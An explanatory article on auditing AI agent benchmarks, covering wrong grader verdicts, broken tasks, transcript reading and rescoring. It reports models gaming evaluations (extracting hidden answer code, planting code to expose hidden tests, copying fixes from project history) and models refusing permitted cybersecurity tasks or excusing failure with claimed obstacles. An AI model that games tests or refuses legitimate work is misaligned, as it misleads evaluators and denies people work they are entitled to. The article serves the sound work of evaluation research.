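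The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. WorkArena's 0 out of 24 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, and WebArena's 5 out of 23 with one from about 10% to 42%. The overall 15.3% also depends on the mix of benchmarks and agents. A stronger agent would have fewer genuine failures, but broken tasks would still stop it, so wrong verdicts would probably make up a larger share of its fails.

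Among the 122 genuine failures, 39% came from poor checking and 35% from poor planning. Only 14% came from execution, such as clicking the wrong button. The remaining 11% were ambiguous or fitted none of the groups. The most common single error, in 36 trials, was repeating an action without noticing that it had changed nothing. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results". Dong and colleagues suggest that a simple program could flag repeated actions that leave the screen unchanged. They haven't tested one, and it would need to ignore pages that were slow to load.

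### The readers are raters too

People who read transcripts disagree, as other raters do, so at least two should label each transcript independently, and the team should report how often they agree. Anthropic lists tired reviewers and differences between reviewers among the drawbacks of reading transcripts by hand.

In the computer-use audit, the two models agreed on the label for 139 of the 150 trials, with a kappa of 0.71. They agreed much less about why agents had failed, with a kappa of 0.41. A team can therefore trust its count of genuine failures more than its breakdown of their causes.

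Dong and colleagues found that the two human groups agreed on 85.6% of their 104 trials (kappa 0.59). A human group and a model agreed on 76% to 82%, but kappa was only 0.19 to 0.32 because most of the trials were genuine failures. The 104 trials include every trial on which the models disagreed, so agreement would probably be higher on a random sample.

The choice of reader still made a large difference to the result. On the same 104 trials, one human group considered 20.2% of the fail verdicts wrong, the other human group and GPT-5.5 each considered 13.5% wrong, and Claude considered 7.7% wrong. The confidence interval around 15.3% accounts only for which trials the researchers happened to sample, so the real uncertainty is wider. On average, the people also found more wrong verdicts than the models did, so the 46 trials that only the models read may contain a few more wrong verdicts than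 the models found.

Hindsight is hard to remove from an audit of failures. Every trial in this audit had failed, and the labels presuppose failure, so the readers knew the score before they formed a view. That might lead some readers to expect a mistake by the agent and others to look for one by the grader. Mixing in trials that passed and hiding all the scores would prevent both. Seeing the reference solution too early also causes hindsight bias, because a requirement looks obvious once the reader knows it.

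Agents' own explanations can also mislead readers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* quotes a model that gave up on a cybersecurity task because of "an obstacle that, given our current constraints, appears to be insurmountable". The obstacle it reported was a lack of access to the files it needed. Whether a reader labels the task broken or the failure genuine will depend on whether they believe such a message or take it as an excuse. They can find out which label is right by checking whether the files were there and whether anyone else has solved the task.

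Readers are more likely to side with the grader when evidence is missing. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its verdicts and Claude changed 13. GPT-5.5 then judged 8 fails to be wrong, down from 14, and Claude judged 6 to be wrong, down from 10. Kappa between the two models fell from 0.71 to 0.60. Evaluators who keep only the text of a transcript may therefore judge failures to be fairer than they are. For the refund agent, the team should save what each tool returned and the state of the database before and after every trial.

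### Why passes need reading too

Checking only the failures can raise an agent's score but not lower it. Suppose the refund agent passes 780 of 1,000 trials, and readers find that 15% of the failures and 5% of the passes were graded incorrectly. Correcting the failures adds 33 passes, which raises the score from 78% to 81.3%. Correcting the passes removes 39, so the score after both corrections is 77.4%. The error rate was lower among passes, but there were so many more passes that correcting them changed the score more.

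METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, shows the same effect on real data. METR read failed trials and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed abilities the agent lacked. It also had another model check 385 trials for cheating. That model flagged 27, and people confirmed 14. METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depends on which of these findings one applies:

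| | All tasks | Without the seven problem tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating counts as a pass | 3 h 48 min | 5 h 15 min |
| Cheating counts as a fail | 2 h 42 min | 3 h 28 min |

Reviewing only the failures would give 5 hours 15 minutes, and reviewing only the passes would give 2 hours 42 minutes. METR therefore calls its review of failed trials "a highly biased procedure" and kept the lower figure as its main estimate. All four figures lie within that estimate's confidence interval (1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes), so none of this changed METR's conclusions about risk.

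The treatment of passes mattered far more half a year later, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, more than 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if those trials are left out. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

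METR counts a trial as cheating if the agent gained by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallowed. The first of the four questions therefore applies to passes too, because it is only fair to fault an agent for breaking a restriction if it could have known about it. METR notes that the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. Extracting a hidden answer is clearly cheating, since the agent hasn't done the work the task was meant to measure. The airline loophole is harder to classify because using it solved the customer's problem.

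Some undeserved passes involve no cheating. The developers of CORE-Bench mention that an earlier version of τ²-bench counted empty responses as successful. In Anthropic's tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by looking at the history of previous trials, which the evaluators had left in the environment.

A pass can also be correct and still mean less than readers assume. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automated tests on 38% of a set of real software problems, but none of the patches METR then reviewed by hand was ready to merge. Those passes were correct if the task was only to make the code work, but not if it was to produce code that a project would accept. Readers therefore have to know what the score is supposed to measure before they can label a pass right or wrong.

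### Which transcripts to read

To estimate how many verdicts are wrong, a team needs random samples of both fails and passes. If a reader finds no wrong verdict in 59 random fails, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its fails are wrong, as long as the reader would have noticed a wrong verdict. Trials of the same task often fail for the same reason, so ten of them may add little more evidence than one, and the sample should be spread over many tasks.

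To find faults quickly, it is better to pick the transcripts most likely to contain them. Dubois and colleagues suggest several kinds:

- trials with tool errors, or that ended at or near a limit on messages or tokens, which may point to a fault in the environment;
- passes that took suspiciously few steps, which may mean the agent found a shortcut;
- trials that only just passed or only just failed;
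- tasks that the same agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails;
- easy tasks failed by an agent that solved much harder ones.

Readers can't apply the share of wrong verdicts in a sample like this to the whole evaluation, because the team chose transcripts that looked suspicious. Dubois and colleagues also point out that readers can get through more transcripts by reading only the beginning and end of some, or a few turns on either side of an important moment. They recommend ruling out faults in the environment before drawing conclusions about the agent.

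A team comparing several agents should apply every correction to all of them. Opus 4.5 scored 95% on CORE-Bench after its answers were regraded by hand, so that score isn't comparable with older ones from the uncorrected grader. When METR checked the effect of dropping its seven problem tasks, the time horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both rose by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models barely changed.

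### What counting adds to reading

Reading a few dozen transcripts can reveal a problem, but not how common it is. The UK AI Security Institute combined reading with counting in a study of 6,390 transcripts, many of them more than 10,000 words long. The transcripts came from nine models that each made ten attempts at every one of 71 cybersecurity tasks that required finding a hidden piece of text.

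The researchers first read some failed trials from ten of the tasks and noticed that some models refused to do the work, while others gave up partway through and asked the user for help. They then searched all the transcripts for signs of these problems. About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and in those, 95% of the model's messages were some version of an apology and a refusal. The model usually typed the refusal into the tool for submitting answers, which it used about 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

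Those trials are genuine failures by the definitions used here, because the agent didn't do what the task asked. But they don't show that the model lacked the skill, and the institute concluded that it couldn't say whether the model was able to solve tasks it had never attempted. That distinction would matter less to a company that uses an agent to handle refunds, since customers who are refused a valid refund don't care whether the agent could have paid it. Recording refusals as a separate cause of genuine failure lets readers use the results both to assess the model's skill and to judge whether the agent does its job.

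Counting also revealed faults that a reader of individual transcripts could easily miss. Two models hardly used their reasoning mode even though the researchers had set it to "high". Several models often wrote messages without calling a tool, although the scaffold expected a tool call every time, and different prompts might have improved their scores. A check of transcript lengths found no transcript so short that the model must have guessed the answer at once or the grader must have been broken.

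Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals in another set of cybersecurity trials by searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but missed some clear cases because models refused in so many different ways. A language model can recognise more of them and may be the only practical option for a very large collection. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AI reviewers to look for cheating because it had too many transcripts for people to read. People still have to check what an AI reviewer finds. METR has several people review every trial that its automatic or manual checks flag before it changes a score. Checking only flagged trials can't reveal what the AI reviewer missed, so a team should also test it on known examples. METR's cheating detector caught 95% of the examples already found in other models, although a new model may cheat in ways those examples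 don't cover.

The UK AI Security Institute lists similar weaknesses in its own study. It ran its language-model scans on only part of the collection and assumed the results were accurate when charting them. It also had no fixed protocol for the manual reading. It recommends one that specifies which features to record, and a sampling method that gives statistical bounds on how common each feature is. Defining a fault before reading starts would also help. The institute offers two definitions: a feature that changes what the results can show about a model's abilities, or a failure that would disappear with slightly better prompting or tools. Under the second definition, many failures in the CORE-Bench example would count as faults even though the grader was right to reject the work.

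## Auditing a whole benchmark for unfair tasks

Developers who read transcripts find unfair tasks one at a time, and only after agents have attempted them. They can find many of the same faults earlier and with less effort by testing the tasks and graders directly. They can then estimate how much the remaining faults distort an agent's score.

### Checks that need no transcript

Suppose the refund company has 100 test conversations, each with a simulated customer, an order database and a grader. Three checks are cheap enough to run on all of them:

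1. *Run the reference solution.* A script makes the correct refund and sends the confirmation. The grader should pass it.
2. *Submit nothing.* An agent that stops without doing any work should fail.
3. *Compare the instructions with the grader.* Someone lists everything the grader checks and looks for the place where the agent could have learned of each requirement.

Developers often call the first an *oracle run* and the second a *nop run*, from "no operation".

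The second check is worth running, even if it may sound obvious. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent returning only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and outperformed an agent based on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks ask for something the airline forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader passed both agents that did nothing and agents that knew the rules and refused. If the refund company tests whether its agent turns down invalid requests, the grader has to check that the agent told the customer it was refusing.

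The third check finds faults that show up only when the parts of a task are compared. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026) describes two from ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific data-analysis tasks. In one task, the instructions named a file to analyse, but the reference solution used a different one. Another task required a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grader checked for names such as "Foscarnet". Human reviewers had missed both faults in several rounds of review. Running the reference solution can miss such faults too, because its author usually shares the unstated assumptions built into the grader.

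A team can also submit work that is wrong in a known way. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues did this with a system they built at Meta to turn the company's past code changes into benchmarks (*Benchmark Factory*, 2026). On 142 tasks, their AI judge passed every original change and rejected every submission that contained only a comment, a change meant for another task, or padding of the right length. But it passed 8 to 28% of submissions with only the first half of the original change's files, so it may sometimes accept unfinished work. For refund tasks, a team could submit a refund of the right amount to the wrong customer, or a refund with no confirmation.

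Shahidi and colleagues also check that stronger models score higher than weaker ones. This check is useful but easy to pass. When they deliberately used a bad grader that read only the agent's account of its work, not the code, it still ranked the models correctly. Its pass rate of 90 to 96% revealed the problem.

### Two conditions for a fair score

Zhu and colleagues reduce all this to two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. The refund task lacks this if someone forgot to put the customer's order in the database. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes a trial if and only if the agent completed the task. The refund task lacks this if the order is there but the grader rejects a correct refund.

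They assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found each kind of flaw in seven of them. In the worst case, an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of the jobs. Caban argues that developers should check the tasks before they measure agreement between raters, because no agreement statistic can correct for a biased set of tasks.

### OpenAI's two audits of SWE-bench

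SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark behind METR's study of maintainers, is a subset of SWE-bench, which was released in 2023. Both use tests that the projects' developers wrote for their own fixes, and the agent can't see those tests. They can easily reject a different fix that works equally well. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems to screen out unfair ones, and kept 500.

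Even that wasn't enough. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, describes a second review, of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems:

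- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on a particular way of writing the fix. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One project had solved three problems with a single change. The task describes one of them, and the tests cover all three.
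- The other 5.1% had various faults.

Those 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that solved every problem except these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Much of the remaining room for improvement was therefore on faulty problems.

GPT-5.2 still solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release history. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. A task with a hidden requirement can therefore test whether the answer was in the agent's training data.

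OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and showed fewer signs of this problem. In mid-2026 it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains how it audited SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents, which could access the project's code and run tests, then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process labelled 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

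| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks that engineers reviewed in the audit | 138 | 286 |
| Why those tasks | o3 often failed them | A filter flagged them |
| Faulty, according to the engineers | 82 | 249 |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16% | 34% |

The last row doesn't show that SWE-bench Pro is the worse benchmark. The engineers never reviewed the other 362 tasks in the first audit or the other 445 in the second. OpenAI also counted more kinds of fault the second time. It included tests that check too little and so pass incomplete work, as well as tests that are too strict, missing requirements and misleading instructions. The two counts for SWE-bench Pro aren't completely independent, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own view. The engineers' judgments about the kind of fault overlapped with the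 agents' in 74% of cases.

The faults can be tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task whose description specified one space where the hidden test required two.

The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. That leaves about 180 tasks whose main fault should make correct work fail. The best model had scored 80.3%, so it failed only about 144 tasks in total and must have passed at least 36 of those 180. It may have guessed what the tests required, remembered the original fix, or copied it. According to The Decoder, some models had taken the solution from the project's record of past changes. Faulty tasks can therefore give an advantage to agents that guess well or cheat.

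### When no agent passes a task

Tasks that nobody can pass are the most valuable part of a new benchmark, unless they are broken and therefore worthless. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the hard tasks from the broken ones using the records of Terminal-Bench 3, which cover 639 tasks and 28,801 trials. On 125 tasks, no agent had an honest pass. A pass counted as honest only if it came from an ordinary trial, which excluded runs of the reference solution, empty submissions and trials in which the agent was told to pass by any means.

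The September 2026 study put the 125 tasks through a series of questions and labelled each task at the first "yes":

| Question | Label | Tasks | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reference solution fail? | Broken reference solution | 14 | Repair the solution, grader or task |
| Did faults in the infrastructure cause at least half of the failures? | Limited by infrastructure | 8 | Fix the environment and run it again |
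| Is there firm evidence that an agent can pass by getting round the grader? | Passable only by cheating | 4 | Redesign or remove it |
| Did the reference solution pass every time anyone ran it? | Candidate for a truly unsolved task | 78 | Keep it |
| None of the above | Not known to be solvable | 21 | Collect more evidence |

A score of 0% means little without this information, as two of the tasks show. In one, agents failed all 33 attempts, typically after writing about 275,000 tokens (words or parts of words), although the reference solution worked. In the other, infrastructure failures ended all 18 attempts before the agent had done any real work.

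The 78 remaining tasks have not all been shown to be hard. A passing reference solution shows that the grader accepts that solution's approach, but the grader may reject every other correct one. This screen would have missed the `get_annotation` problem, because the original fix used that name. Agents may also have failed at something incidental, such as installing software, before reaching the part meant to be difficult.

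Only one run of the reference solution was recorded for 53 of the 78 tasks. If an unstable task's reference solution works 70% of the time, a single run will miss the problem 70% of the time. Five runs would all pass only 17% of the time, so it is worth running the reference solution several times. It is better still to have someone who hasn't seen the solution do the task.

Developers can't find unfair tasks from low pass rates alone. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also studied 555 proposed tasks that never made it into the benchmark. Agents passed the ambiguous ones 17% of the time on average and the broken or unstable ones 18%, but a good, difficult task might have a similar pass rate. Tasks with graders that agents could trick had an average pass rate of 41%, which wouldn't look suspicious. These averages are approximate because a language model assigned the reasons for rejection in a single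 pass.

### Automated auditors

Comparing every task's instructions with its grader is slow, and reviewers overlook things. Two papers from April and May 2026 used language models for the comparison.

In the April paper, Tu and colleagues give a model the instructions, reference solution, grader and environment settings for one task and ask it to look for contradictions. To find out how much this misses, they tried it on 50 bioinformatics tasks that experts had already reviewed. The experts had revised 17 of them to fix 24 faults, 21 of which were details missing from the instructions. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 of the 24 faults exactly. Five models together identified 20, for less than $15.

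The five models also produced 383 findings, many of which were duplicates, trivial complaints or disputes over reasonable choices. Counting only faults that at least three models identified would have left less to read, but it would have caught only 11 of the 24 faults. But sorting the 272 findings that matched none of the faults the experts had found took under an hour, and 24 of those findings pointed to serious contradictions in five tasks. In one of these tasks, the reference solution dropped two samples, which the instructions didn't mention. All five models noticed this, but the experts had not.

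*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, May 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks. The share ranged from 13% in mathematics to 42% in safety and alignment. One faulty question is what kind of building a painting was made for. The answer key gives a royal palace, but the painting is a fresco by Fra Angelico in a Florentine convent.

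When people checked 56 of the major findings, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. Wang and colleagues also compared the auditor's findings, this time using Opus 4.6, with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had made independently. The auditor had found 14 of the 21 repaired faults. It therefore reports some false faults and misses some real ones, so the true share of faulty tasks could be above or below 25.7%. An auditor this accurate is very useful for choosing which tasks people should examine first, but it isn't accurate enough to decide by itself which tasks to remove.

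Shahidi and colleagues also found missing details when they had their own benchmarks checked in November 2026. Three engineers reviewed 58 verdicts by the AI judge on 30 tasks and rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the judge failed an agent on a task whose description left out something in the original code change. Most of the arguable verdicts followed the same pattern. The judge compared each agent's work with the original change and marked it down for details the agent could not have known.

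Only one engineer rated each task, and that engineer could see the judge's reasoning, so the check doesn't show how often two engineers would agree. It also doesn't prove that wrong passes are rare, since a sample of this size could easily miss them. But it does show why comparing strong models with weak ones isn't enough. A missing detail can lower every model's score by about the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

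### How the errors change a score

Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks. In the audit of failed computer-use trials described earlier, Dong and colleagues found that 10.7% of the fail verdicts were wrong fails and 4.7% came from broken tasks. If the same rates apply to this agent's 40 failures, about 4.3 of them should have been passes and about 1.9 should not count at all:

corrected score = (60 + 4.28) / (100 − 1.88) = 64.28 / 98.12 ≈ 65.5%

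The audit's confidence intervals allow anything from about 63% to 69%. So far, only the failures have changed. Suppose that a tenth of the passes are wrong as well:

corrected score = (60 + 4.28 − 6) / (100 − 1.88) = 58.28 / 98.12 ≈ 59.4%

The agent's corrected score is now slightly below its original score. With these error rates, the two corrections cancel out when 9% of passes are wrong. As in the earlier example of 1,000 refund trials, auditing only the failures overstates the agent's performance. Dong and colleagues sampled no passes, so the 10% rate is an assumption, but a plausible one given how many patches METR's maintainers rejected after they had passed the automated tests.

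*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) has the same bias. They tested GPT-5.5 in four set-ups on 165 tasks from WebArena and had people review only the trials that the grader failed. In each set-up, between 9 and 14 of these trials had been failed wrongly, and correcting them raised the scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. These wrong fails made up 8 to 11% of the failures, close to the overall rate that Dong and colleagues found. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, reported that faults in WebArena's text matching *overstated* agents' performance by 5.2%. Both results can be right, because a grader that matches text can reject a correct answer with unusual wording and accept a wrong one that contains the expected words.

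Correcting the failures can also change a comparison between set-ups. In one comparison, Gan and colleagues allowed GPT-5.5 either 15 or 25 steps per task. The grader passed 49 tasks with 15 steps and only 43 with 25, which made the extra steps look harmful. After the review, the totals were 58 and 57.

### Repairing, rescoring and dropping tasks

A team that finds an unfair task can repair it and rerun the agents, rescore the existing trials, or drop the task for every agent.

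Repairing unfair tasks is usually best, because the benchmark keeps testing everything it was meant to test. But repair takes the most work, and scores on the repaired version can be higher or lower than older ones and aren't comparable with them. After ScienceAgentBench's developers repaired it, four of the five results that Tu and colleagues list rose by 0.3 to 2.0 points, and one fell by 1.9.

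Rescoring is cheaper than rerunning the agent, and it works well when only the grader was flawed and the team saved the agent's output. The corrected grader should rescore the passes as well as the failures. Rescoring can't help when the instructions misled the agent, since nobody knows what it would have done with better ones.

Dropping a task needs no new trials, but it changes what the benchmark measures. If every partial-refund task is faulty, dropping them all leaves partial refunds untested. Dropping also tends to raise scores, because agents fail many of the tasks that auditors flag. When Wang and colleagues removed every task with a major or minor fault, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three systems kept their places, but one system further down rose eight places and another fell eight. When they removed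 only the tasks with major faults, most systems moved by no more than two places, so rankings can depend on what counts as a fault.

Suppose agents A and B tie, each passing 60 of 100 tasks, and 10 of the tasks have a hidden requirement. A passed 2 of those 10 and B passed 8. If the team drops all ten, A scores 64% and B scores 58%. There is a good case for dropping them, but anyone who has seen these scores and prefers one of the agents will find it hard to judge that case fairly.

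A company that audits a benchmark may have a stake in the result, as the audits of SWE-bench Pro show. The Decoder reports that in mid-June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its index of coding agents. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, on which its agent had scored 31 points, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. The benchmark's faults are real, and Artificial Analysis had a good reason of its own to replace it, because models were copying answers. But OpenAI might not have looked as hard at a benchmark on which its agent was ahead.

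The best protection is to fix the rule for handling faulty tasks before seeing which agents gain from it. The rule should define which faults count, what evidence they require, who decides and which remedy follows, and it should apply to every agent. Shahidi and colleagues built a similar restriction into their system. The system may rewrite tasks that don't separate strong models from weak ones, but it may not change the grader, because it could then get the expected ranking by altering the measurement. Wang and colleagues worry that someone could inflate a score by choosing which flagged tasks to exclude, so they publish the evidence for each finding and show the rankings under stated exclusion rules instead of a single "cleaned" leaderboard. Gan and colleagues recommend reporting raw and corrected scores together.

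The refund company might have two support staff, who don't know which agents passed, review every task that a control run or an automated auditor flags. If both say that a competent colleague couldn't have known a requirement, the team would repair the task and rerun every agent on it. If the reviewers disagree, the team would keep the task and publish the score with and without it.
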